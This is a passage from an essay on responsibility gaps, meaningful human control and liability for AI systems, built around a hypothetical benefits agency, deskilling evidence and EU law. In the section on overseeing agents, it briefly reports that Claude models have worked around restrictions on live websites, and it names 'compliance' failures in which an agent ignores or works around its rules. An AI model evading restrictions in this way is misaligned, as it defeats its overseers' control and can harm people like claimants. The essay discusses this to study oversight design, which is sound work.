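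The gaps of obligation reinforce one another. The supplier's managers can assume that the agency will check whether the model suits its claimants, while the director assumes that the supplier has already checked. Both assumptions are understandable, and a single conversation might correct them. The gaps of virtue are harder to close by talking, because telling the caseworker that careful checking is important would not give them more time for each file.

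### How artificial agents crowd out the duty

Automation can weaken active responsibility long before anything goes wrong, partly by giving people fewer occasions to use their judgment. A caseworker without a model could check 24 files in an eight-hour day, at 20 minutes per file. Over the months, they might learn that one large employer always reports wages late, which makes honest workers look dishonest. A caseworker who confirms a model's flags sees more files but learns less from each. They also never see the files the model passed over, so they cannot tell whether the flagged claimants differ from the rest.

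Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists what a human supervisor needs in order to take responsibility for an AI system's proposals. The supervisor must know the system well enough to understand what it proposes, be able to weigh the relevant moral and legal considerations, and have enough time for a critical review. An agency can add a human supervisor to the process without meeting any of these conditions.

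Extra layers of checking can also lead people to assume that someone else will catch the errors. Suppose three people check each decision independently and each catches 90% of errors. Then only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If each relaxes because the other two are there, and catches 50%, one error in eight gets through. A single careful person would have let through one in ten. If one of the three checkers is a program with a reputation for accuracy, the other two have an even better excuse to relax.

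People can also use a machine to avoid facing a duty. A director who asks a supplier for "savings" may avoid thinking about claimants, much as people in the die-roll experiments turned a machine's dial toward profit without explicitly telling it to cheat.

### Skills that fade

A person can still have a duty after losing the skill it requires. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) notes that numerous trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with this help.

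Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues asked what happens when the help is missing. Their study, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, in August 2025, covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres then used it in some examinations but not in others. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after:

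| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall in the adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI. Among 1,000 patients, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 105. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

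The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with AI, they found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Trials usually find that AI increases detection, so the patients or the working conditions may also have changed.

If AI did cause the fall, doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost a skill, since three months is a short time to forget something that takes years to learn. Someone who has come to expect a mark on the screen may search less actively when none appears. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was partly to blame. A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how well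 both groups do without it.

An older experiment with pilots suggests that some skills are more vulnerable than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still read instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who had let their thoughts wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. This is a problem for active responsibility, because preventing harm depends heavily on noticing that something is wrong.

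The Polish doctors still had a duty to find adenomas, and nothing suggests they cared about it less. If their ability did decline, they had little chance of noticing, because doctors usually don't learn about the adenomas they miss. Only someone who compares detection rates over hundreds of patients can see the change. So a hospital that introduces such a system takes on a new duty to measure how well its doctors work without it.

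### Why blame and liability are no substitute

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons why the threat of punishment by the courts will not make people careful enough. Liability usually depends on provable harm, so it misses risky conduct that happens to end well. The state cannot watch everything that professionals do, and should not try. Large companies may also easily afford compensation.

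Suppose a supplier can skip a test that costs £50,000. If it does, claimants have a 10% chance of tracing their losses to the model and winning £300,000. Skipping the test then costs £30,000 on average, so a supplier that cares only about money will skip it. Compensation of £600,000 would make skipping the test more expensive than running it, but only if claimants could still prove what caused their losses. A supplier whose engineers think they owe claimants a working model would run the test anyway.

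Liability also works badly when many people each do a little harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci borrow the example of pollution, where it makes little sense to sue each person for their share, although each may deserve some criticism. Similarly, ten departments might each pass on slightly outdated records, when no single department's records would harm anyone on their own.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society can accept some accidents for which nobody is to blame, provided that failures are as rare as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this standard gives engineers no incentive to go beyond the current state of the art. This matters because how safe the technology can become depends partly on whether people try to improve it.

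Pesch argues that too much blame can make people less responsible. He accepts that expecting to answer for an action encourages people to think about it beforehand. But when consequences are hard to foresee, he argues, fear of punishment makes people avoid choices, hide behind rules, and use apologies to reduce the penalty. He recommends more forgiveness, and holds that complexity is a reason to take responsibility rather than an excuse for avoiding it.

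American aviation has tried to combine the two. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. This leniency makes sense because the reports help prevent accidents, so it would make less sense for a director who knew about a model's errors and told nobody.

### How neglected duties lead to later gaps

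If the analyst never records why they chose the threshold, the minister will not be able to explain it when parliament asks two years later. The gap in public accountability began earlier, when nobody thought it was their job to record the reason.

Assigning a duty in advance makes it easier to blame someone later, even if that person neglects the duty. Suppose the director never asks how well the model works on this agency's claimants, and later says truthfully that nobody knew about the errors. If the director had a clear duty to ask, this ignorance is no excuse. But if the director and the supplier's managers each had good reason to think that the other would ask, they may all have a fair excuse, which would leave a gap in culpability.

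Lack of ability can instead shift blame up to whoever could have provided the necessary training, if that person knew or should have known that it was missing. An untrained soldier has at least a partial excuse, but the officer who sent the soldier out with an unfamiliar weapon may not.

### Whether a neglected duty is a gap at all

If a responsibility gap included every duty that nobody fulfils, it would cover every broken promise. Someone who promises to lock a door and forgets has done something wrong, but nobody would call that a responsibility gap. The same seems true of the IT manager. If she had a duty to consider the people who use her products, she neglected it, and "active responsibility gap" looks like a new name for negligence.

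The objection holds for Lund, who had a duty to give sound engineering advice, knew the risk, and had the authority to insist. It is less convincing for the caseworker, who has 2.4 minutes to do a check that takes 20. If nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks maintain, the caseworker has no duty to check every file properly. But the claimants are still owed a proper check, and whoever set the pace has a duty to make one possible.

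Imagining a more conscientious person in the same job helps tell these cases apart. Such a vice president might have stood by the advice to delay the launch, so that failure was largely personal. A more conscientious caseworker would still have only 2.4 minutes per file. It makes sense to reserve the word "gap" for failures like the caseworker's, which would probably recur whoever held the job, because replacing or punishing that person would not prevent them.

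On this narrower definition, the IT manager may be part of a gap and still be to blame. She could have listened to her users' complaints, and being typical does not excuse her. But if her whole industry has taught people to ignore side effects, blaming her would change little by itself, because her successor would probably ignore them too.

### Duties about effects that nobody can predict

The argument from unpredictability seems to apply to the duty to prevent harm as much as to blame for it. If nobody can be blamed for harm they could not foresee, it is hard to see how anyone can have a duty to prevent it. Van de Poel and Sand point out that some risks of new technologies cannot be discovered until they have occurred.

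Fabio Tollon (2022), in *Is AI a Problem for Forward Looking Moral Responsibility?*, rejects this worry. A duty regarding a system seems to require some control over it, which its makers may lose if it keeps learning after release. But Tollon argues that assessing a technology involves more than predicting its consequences. Its makers can also ask what it means for the society that will use it. At the benefits agency, somebody could ask, without knowing the program's error rate, whether people accused on the basis of its output should have to prove their innocence.

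Tollon shows that a duty to reflect remains even when outcomes are unpredictable, but reflection alone would not stop the unforeseen harm. Other duties might limit that harm. Van de Poel has proposed treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Those who run the experiment should start small, contain the risks, watch what happens and be ready to stop, all of which they can do without knowing what will go wrong.

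Such precautions have limits too. Suppose the agency first tries its model on 500 flagged files and checks every one thoroughly. If an unexpected fault affects one flag in 1,000, the trial has only about a 39% chance of revealing it. If the trial misses the fault, a caseworker who confirms 200 flags a day for 220 days would stop about 44 people's payments because of it in the first year. The agency could repay them if it kept checking a sample of files and let people appeal easily. A trial offers much less protection against harm that nobody can undo.

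Buddeberg recommends the "heuristic of fear" for dangers of that kind. The philosopher Hans Jonas, who proposed it, thought that people should give more weight to warnings of disaster than to hopes of improvement. This is sensible when one possible outcome is catastrophic and waiting does little harm, but it is poor advice for the hospital whose program would halve the number of missed cancers, because doctors there would miss more cancers during the delay.

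### People with little power

Active responsibility may also seem to require the most from people who can do the least. The caseworker needs the job, and a lone objection is unlikely to change the model. Telling such people to be more responsible can be another way of making them a moral crumple zone.

Buddeberg argues that people share this responsibility. She draws on Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshops. Nobody who buys a shirt intends to exploit anyone, but customers, companies and governments together keep the exploitation going. Young observed that people in such a system readily excuse themselves by saying they didn't know, were working for somebody else, or had no power. She proposed that everyone who contributes to an unjust process has a duty to work with others to change it. This duty does not imply guilt, and its extent depends partly on how much power a person has and how much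 they benefit.

Young included the exploited workers themselves among those who share the duty, because they understand the problem and have the strongest motive to solve it. Buddeberg applies this to the people in East Africa and South-East Asia who prepare data for AI systems. Drawing on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, she describes how they often work on very short contracts, under surveillance and for extremely low pay. They may be the first to notice that the data is poor. But employers can easily replace workers who complain, so it seems harsh to say that those who stay silent have failed in a duty. Young's view is more plausible if the duty is to join others when a real opportunity arises.

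Sharing a duty also brings back the problem of many hands. If everyone who builds, buys or uses AI is responsible for making it just, each can wait for the others to act. Buddeberg takes a partial solution from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people are jointly responsible for identifying problems and making sure somebody is assigned to deal with them. At the benefits agency, nobody may have a duty to test the model on seasonal workers, but anyone who notices this, even a caseworker, can send a short email asking whose job it should be. If managers ignore the email, they can no longer say that nobody raised the matter.

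Some employees have tried to act on such a duty together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. An employee who thinks this is moving too fast can do little alone, because a colleague can take over a task they refuse, and if their company slows down, its rivals may not.

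In van de Poel and Sand's terms, the signatories did not have a gap of obligation about the pace of AI, since they treated a problem that no single employee had caused as partly theirs. By signing together, they also got around their lack of individual power. On Young's view, they have more responsibility than the data workers because they help to build the systems and their employers cannot replace them as easily. But signing a letter is a small part of active responsibility. An engineer who signs it still has to report a failed safety test, and the letter gives no one a specific duty to act if the government declines.

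According to Buddeberg, *Feeding the Machine* describes two ways workers can pressure AI companies, "sounding the alarm" and "blocking the flow". The letter is an example of the first. Google employees came closer to the second in 2018, when thousands asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

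## Designing systems that people can answer for

A caseworker with 2.4 minutes per file cannot check it properly, however hard they try. Somebody has to change the job, and the theory of meaningful human control is the best-known account of what that change should achieve.

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with making it known from 2013 onwards. The idea was that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target does not really control the attack. Many governments welcomed this idea, partly because they could support it without banning every autonomous weapon or agreeing on what "autonomous" means or what makes control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van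 den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define meaningful control.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

In engineering, a person controls a machine if what the person does reliably determines what the machine does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start instead from a theory of how people control their own actions, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. It holds that a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it meets two requirements.

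First, the process must respond to reasons. If there were a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise a strong reason to go out, such as a stranger in the street who needs help, but be unable to act on it.

Second, the process must be the person's own, which involves accepting that others may fairly react to its results. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. A brainwashed person, by contrast, may respond to reasons, but through a process that someone else put there.

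Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to machines by treating a machine as part of the process through which people decide and act. At the benefits agency, that process includes the model, the caseworker, the threshold and the rules about when payments stop.

### Tracking and tracing

The first requirement becomes the tracking condition, under which a system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that "system" here means the technology, people and organisation together. The machine does not have to understand any reasons if the people around it can.

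We can test for tracking by asking what a system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the snow rather than the animal.

The same test works on the benefits agency if we change only whether a flagged claimant is entitled to the money. If the caseworker confirms every flag, the payments stop either way, so the agency is tracking the flag. The fact that 98% of flags are correct does not show that the agency is tracking entitlement, just as the program's good results did not show that it could recognise a wolf.

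The second requirement becomes the tracing condition. At least one person who helps design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may fairly hold them accountable for those effects. In their 2021 version, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the person must be able to do what that role requires.

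Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect the two conditions to protect different forms of responsibility:

| | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Brings in people whose plans shaped the outcome, such as the company and regulator behind the Tempe test car | Prevents both scapegoating and impunity, by matching roles to what people can do |
| Moral accountability | Gives more people a duty to explain their choices | Keeps users, such as doctors, able to explain their decisions |
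| Public accountability | Extends the duty to explain to companies and regulators | Keeps officials, and not only contractors, able to explain the system |
| Active responsibility | Helps managers and designers notice conflicts between values early | Gives people the knowledge, opportunity and motivation to prevent harm |

They leave open how far the approach would actually close the four gaps.

### Redesigning the benefits agency

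To meet the tracking condition, the agency needs a new rule. It may open a file in response to a flag, but it may stop payments only after finding that the claimant is not entitled to the money. Five further changes would make it possible to follow that rule and answer for the results.

| Change | What it restores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker has 20 minutes for each file | Moral accountability, because the caseworker can give the claimant a reason under the benefit rules | More staff or fewer flags |
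| The caseworker can reject a flag as easily as confirm it, and payments continue until the check is finished | Culpability, because a caseworker who confirms a wrong flag had a real alternative | Some overpayments last longer |
| Caseworkers learn which errors the model tends to make, and work without it one day a month | Active responsibility, because they keep the skill to notice problems | About 5% of their working time |
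| The director is the named owner of the threshold and must record the reasons for it | Public accountability, because parliament knows whom to question | Slower changes, and a director who can no longer leave the matter to experts |
| The supplier must test the model on this agency's claimants, report known faults and answer auditors' questions | Culpability and public accountability, because ignorance and trade secrecy no longer excuse anyone | A higher price and perhaps fewer bidders |

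The first change is the most expensive. Checking 200 files for 20 minutes each takes 4,000 minutes, and a caseworker has 480 minutes a day, so the agency would need nine caseworkers where it now has one. If each costs £200 a day, the eight extra caseworkers would cost £1,600 a day. If 2% of flags are wrong and the checks catch all four errors, the agency pays £400 for each wrongful decision it prevents. That may be good value, since a claimant who loses their income by mistake can lose their home.

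The agency could also keep one caseworker and raise the threshold until the model flags only 24 files a day. It would then miss some overpayments it now finds. The better option depends on how much the public is willing to pay to avoid wronging claimants, so the director should have to defend the choice.

The changes also depend on one another. Extra time does little for a caseworker whose manager discourages rejections. A director who is responsible for the threshold but never sees the model's error rates is a second moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they lacked the information to prevent.

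Van den Hoven has argued that people who work with a system also have a duty to find out beforehand whether it will let them do their job. A pilot who skips these checks and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible for it because of that earlier failure. But pilots depend on engineers and inspectors, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy. For example, a new caseworker should be able to find out on the first day how often the model is wrong.

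### Four properties that designers can check

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build from directly. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that are more practical. They use two examples, a car that drives itself under a driver's supervision and a hiring program that scores recorded interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice.

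- **A moral operating domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions in which automated driving works. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify also what a system ought and ought not to do. For the hiring program, this might include leaving applicants some say in how they present themselves. Designers may also conclude that nobody should use AI for the task.
- **Compatible pictures of the situation.** People and machines need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. It is dangerous if a driver thinks the car is steering when the software has left the steering to the driver. An employer and a hiring program can likewise differ about what counts as teamwork.
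- **Enough ability and authority.** Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A manager who merely signs off on the program's recommendations has the authority to hire but has stopped using the ability to judge.
- **Links between human decisions and machine actions.** Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Afterwards, others should be able to find the human decisions behind any outcome, so people have to record them.

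The third property identifies the problem at the benefits agency. The caseworker is responsible for all 200 files and has the authority to reject any of them, but has time to check only 24, or 12%. The agency can either raise the caseworker's ability to match the responsibility, as in the redesign above, or admit that the caseworker is responsible for much less than the signature suggests.

The fourth property is easy to satisfy on paper. Longo warns that organisations tend to turn principles such as meaningful human control into logs, checklists and prompts, which may demonstrate control without supporting anyone's judgment. A log entry recording that the caseworker clicked "confirm" at 10:42 links the decision to a person but isn't evidence that the person decided anything. A useful record would also include the fact that made the claimant ineligible.

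### When the relevant reasons conflict

A system that responds to the relevant reasons needs a way to handle reasons that conflict. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) examines three proposals and finds each incomplete.

Veluwenkamp has proposed that systems respond to good reasons, not to whatever reasons a user happens to have. A self-driving car could then refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed. But it might also refuse to take a gambler to a casino. Kozlovski doubts that it should, even if the gambler is about to lose a child's college fund.

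The moral operating domain could solve that problem by excluding passengers' reasons for travelling from the reasons the car is designed to respond to, but the remaining reasons can still conflict.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how close they are to the immediate action. Under their ranking, a self-driving car follows the driver's immediate wish unless it conflicts with a more general aim. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel on her way home but fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes back control because getting home safely outranks her wish to drive.

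Kozlovski replies that reasons sometimes don't settle a choice. Someone deciding between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, even though the two aren't exactly equal. Ranking them would require assuming that a single scale can measure everything that matters.

The agency's threshold may be a choice of this kind. Suppose that with a higher threshold, the agency would wrongly flag three fewer entitled claimants a day but miss £5,000 more in overpayments. Reasonable people could choose either threshold. That is a good reason not to leave the choice to software or treat it as a technical setting, but it isn't an argument against meaningful human control as such, because a person can choose between two defensible options and then answer for the choice.

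A harder problem is that people can control a system for bad purposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They hold that the weapon meets both conditions, because it responds to the commander's reasons and the commander understands it. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to relevant *moral* reasons. It also means that an agency could deliberately stop lawful payments to save money and still have meaningful human control. Such control would make it easy to identify who was to blame without protecting the claimants.

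### When nobody has both the knowledge and the authority

Tracing requires one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. In a large organisation, the people who understand the system are often not the ones who accept responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders accept that role but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both requirements, even though everyone means well and together they know all the relevant facts.

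The obvious remedy is to train commanders, but this may demand too much of them. Dan Saxon, a lawyer cited by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, writes that before using an autonomous weapon a general would have to consider, among other things, how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether anyone could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over.

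Kozlovski notes that the theory deliberately leaves open how much a person has to understand. A sensible standard is that they understand enough to make the decision they are responsible for. The agency's director needs to know how often the model is wrong, which claimants it is wrong about and what happens to them, but not how its weights work. If nobody can find out about these errors and their effects, the agency does not have meaningful human control over its system and should not use it to stop payments.

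The standard is harder to meet when several organisations supply parts of a system. One firm's agent may match bank records correctly while another firm's agent misreads the result. Each firm can understand its own agent without understanding how the agents work together. The agency that combines them is usually the only one that can test the whole system, so it should name someone to do that.

### When the machine leaves no time to judge

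Software can act too quickly for anyone to intervene responsibly. Abbink and colleagues mention a driver who has no time to react when the automation hands back control, and a drone pilot who has a split second to decide on a strike. They also warn against overrating human control, since driving software, unlike a human driver, cannot get drunk.

In the weapons debate, some writers insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argued that it can be enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures before they release the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control in advance, but doubt that existing procedures are good enough for future weapons. Designers can also change a system's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might be under meaningful human control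 in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to agents that carry out long tasks. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent sorts messages, drafts replies and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every action, the agent saves her little time, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may discover too late that the agent told a journalist about unpublished work.

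They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, setting out rules, values, limits and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and why, and revises the agenda. The proposal draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated systems, in which supervisors plan the task, instruct the machine, monitor it, intervene and learn from the result. As automation increases, monitoring becomes less practical, so supervisors have to rely more on the other steps.

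A manager who delegates to a human assistant also sets goals in advance, but can rely on the assistant's training and knowledge of the office, and can ask whether the assistant understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that users don't have this assurance with an AI agent. It may follow each immediate instruction perfectly and still miss the broader purpose, so the user has to state that purpose explicitly.

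Suppose the benefits agency uses an agent that takes 40 steps to investigate each of 200 files. Spending ten seconds on each of those 8,000 steps would take a caseworker more than 22 hours a day. An agenda could require the agent to cite a specific fact that makes a claimant ineligible, and to hand the file to a person whenever two records disagree. Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which such an arrangement can fail, and each points to a different person or team:

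| Failure | Example at the agency | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda does not mention employers who report wages late | Whoever wrote the agenda |
| Translation | Software turns "records disagree" into a test that misses partial mismatches | Whoever configured the agent |
| Compliance | The agent ignores the rule or works around it | Whoever built and tested the agent |
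| Inspection | The logs show the problem, but nobody reads them | Whoever had the job of checking |

Compliance is the weakest point, because an agenda only helps if the agent follows it. Anthropic's Claude models have worked around restrictions on live websites, so a written instruction not to stop payments is a poor safeguard. Giving the agent no access to the payment system would be safer. The other weakness is that people still have to anticipate problems when they write the agenda. Regular inspection helps catch the problems they miss, but not before a claimant has been harmed.

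### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who deny that responsibility gaps exist, think the real danger is a control gap. They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a control gap if its control over what it does is weaker than the moral control it ought to have, or at least to imitate.

How much control is needed depends on the risk. A drunk driver has a control gap because the danger to others is unacceptable, while a careful driver dazzled by the sun does not, even if both cause a crash. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people. A control gap can exist before anyone is harmed, so people can look for one in time to fix it.

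The people who design, make and regulate machines therefore have what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a duty of moral control. They must ensure that a machine is able to act as it should before it gets the chance to act otherwise. If they neglect this duty and harm follows, they are indirectly to blame for it. There are four ways to fulfil it:

- Make the artificial agent a moral agent. This may be possible for an organisation, but not yet for a machine.
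- Provide meaningful human control, so that people and machine together act as a moral agent would.
- Use safety engineering to prevent harm or limit it. The benefits agency could cap the number of payments it stops in a day, and automatically restore payments if nobody has completed a check within a week.
- Use social control, such as laws and certification. Regulators can keep drones away from built-up areas, and parliament could forbid agencies to stop payments because of a score alone.

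The last two reduce how much control a machine needs, so they are useful where human judgment is slow, expensive or unreliable. They also don't require any one person to understand everything. For example, a limit on how long an elevator may keep someone waiting needs no supervisor.

But the approach offers no measure of acceptable risk, and people will disagree about how much risk is acceptable, much as they disagree about whose reasons count. It also covers only part of what responsibility is for. If a model wrongly stopped one payment in a million, its risk might well be acceptable and there would be no control gap. The claimant who lost that payment would still be entitled to a reason, and an agency that relied on safety engineering alone might not be able to give one. Tracing is a better guide than control gaps to making sure that somebody can answer for harm, though a worse guide to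 preventing it.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Governments have begun to write similar ideas into guidance. On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as the world's first framework designed specifically for AI agents. The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, set up technical controls and processes, and enable end users to act responsibly. The government updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

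The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework also applies to organisations that use agents built by others. A Singaporean equivalent of the benefits agency therefore could not leave accountability to its supplier.

Limiting risks in advance resembles safety engineering, and making humans meaningfully accountable resembles tracing. The part about end users needs more care, because telling employees about an agent's limits helps them if they also have the time and authority to act on this. Otherwise, it gives their employer a stronger case for blaming them. A voluntary framework also has the least influence on organisations that want a human signature as cheaply as possible.

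### Evidence that such designs work

Researchers have produced much more theory about meaningful human control than evidence that it improves anything. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, philosophers and designers, arrived at their four properties by discussing the theory among themselves, and illustrated the properties with scenarios.

Researchers have started to measure meaningful human control in partly automated cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) used the concepts of tracking and tracing to study how Tesla users perceive their cars' partial automation. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combined drivers' own reports with measures of their behaviour to examine how far typical ways of sharing control with a car let drivers experience meaningful control, and which objective measures are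 associated with that experience. Other researchers have combined self-reports and behavioural measures in studies of firefighting robots.

Combining them makes sense because the self-driving study described earlier found that drivers who feel more in control are not necessarily more willing to take over. But even a driver who both feels and has control is only one part of the system. These measurements cannot show whether the manufacturer would give a crash victim an explanation, or whether an inquiry would blame the right people.

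Parts of the agency's redesign have better support. In the earlier experiment with unmanned vehicles, people with more time caught more of the system's errors, which suggests that more time per file would help. The experiment does not show that 20 minutes is enough, or that a named owner would set the threshold more carefully.

The agency could test the redesign in ten randomly chosen offices and leave another ten as they are. After a year, it could compare how many planted errors the caseworkers caught, how many entitled claimants lost money, and how many claimants received a reason that an independent reviewer accepted. Auditors could also pick some wrong decisions from each office and time how long it takes to find the person who made the relevant choice. If the redesigned offices did no better, the agency would be spending an extra £1,600 a day on signatures that only make its decisions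 look more responsible.

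## Who pays and who answers for harm that is nobody's fault

A well-designed system will sometimes harm somebody even when everyone took due care. Suppose a delivery robot swerves to avoid a dog and breaks a pedestrian's hip. The maker tested the robot properly, the operator maintained it, and no reasonable precaution would have prevented the accident. Nobody deserves blame, but the pedestrian still has medical bills and questions about what happened. Society can make someone pay the bills, make someone answer for the accident, or accept the injury as a risk of having delivery robots.

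### Making someone pay

Suppose the injury costs the pedestrian €90,000 in treatment and lost earnings. Fault-based liability, the usual rule for accidents, requires the pedestrian to prove that somebody was careless. Nobody was, so the pedestrian receives no compensation.

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. Many legal systems apply it to people who use explosives or keep dangerous animals, who must pay for any damage even if they took every precaution. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) explain in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* that the law can hold people liable because they were at fault, because they could have prevented the harm, or because they benefit from the risk. The robot's maker earns money from it and can do more than anyone else to make it safer. The maker can also spread the cost. If such an accident happens once in three million deliveries, charging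 three cents more per delivery covers it.

When several parties are liable for the same harm, joint and several liability moves the risk that one of them goes bankrupt from the victim to the others. Suppose a court finds that the maker should bear 60% of the loss and the software supplier 40%, but the supplier is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the pedestrian gets €54,000. If they are jointly and severally liable, the pedestrian can collect the whole €90,000 from the maker, which then has to try to recover €36,000 from the supplier.

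Custers and colleagues also describe cases in which several companies may be liable but all escape liability by blaming one another. They suggest presuming that each party involved is liable unless it proves that it owed no duty of care. The companies, rather than the victim, would then have to work out who did what. They also suggest limiting liability where duties are limited. For example, an operator might have to report that a robot swerves too sharply, but not fix it. They acknowledge that such rules could discourage innovation.

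### The law in Europe and California

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so a robot sold in 2025 falls under the old rules.

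ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive will make a company selling an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The directive also covers damage to private property and data, but it would not help the claimant whose benefits stopped, because they lost only money.

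The directive also doesn't guarantee that the pedestrian gets compensation. They don't have to prove carelessness, but they do have to show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Custers and colleagues mention a drone that makes an emergency landing to avoid hitting a passenger aircraft. If it causes damage as it lands, product liability may be hard to apply, because the drone did what it should have done. The same difficulty may arise with a robot that swerves to avoid a dog.

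A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Courts interpreted the old version of this defence narrowly, and member states may abolish the defence. Where it survives, a company could still try to use it for the kind of unforeseeable behaviour Matthias described.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made some fault-based claims easier, for example by letting courts presume that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI system did. That might have helped people whose losses the product rules don't cover, but it would not have helped the pedestrian, because these claims still required somebody to have been careless.

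Some members of the European Parliament want to bring back the withdrawn directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new rules in a debate in October 2026, while the centre-right considered the AI Act sufficient. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. The comparison slightly understates existing law, because the product directive already covers defective AI that injures someone, just as it covers chargers. Van Sparrentak's demand that new rules also cover testing and development is more useful, since a company can cause harm with a model it has not yet put on the market. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed the withdrawn directive with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* He is also concerned about how to assign responsibility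 among the many companies behind a system.

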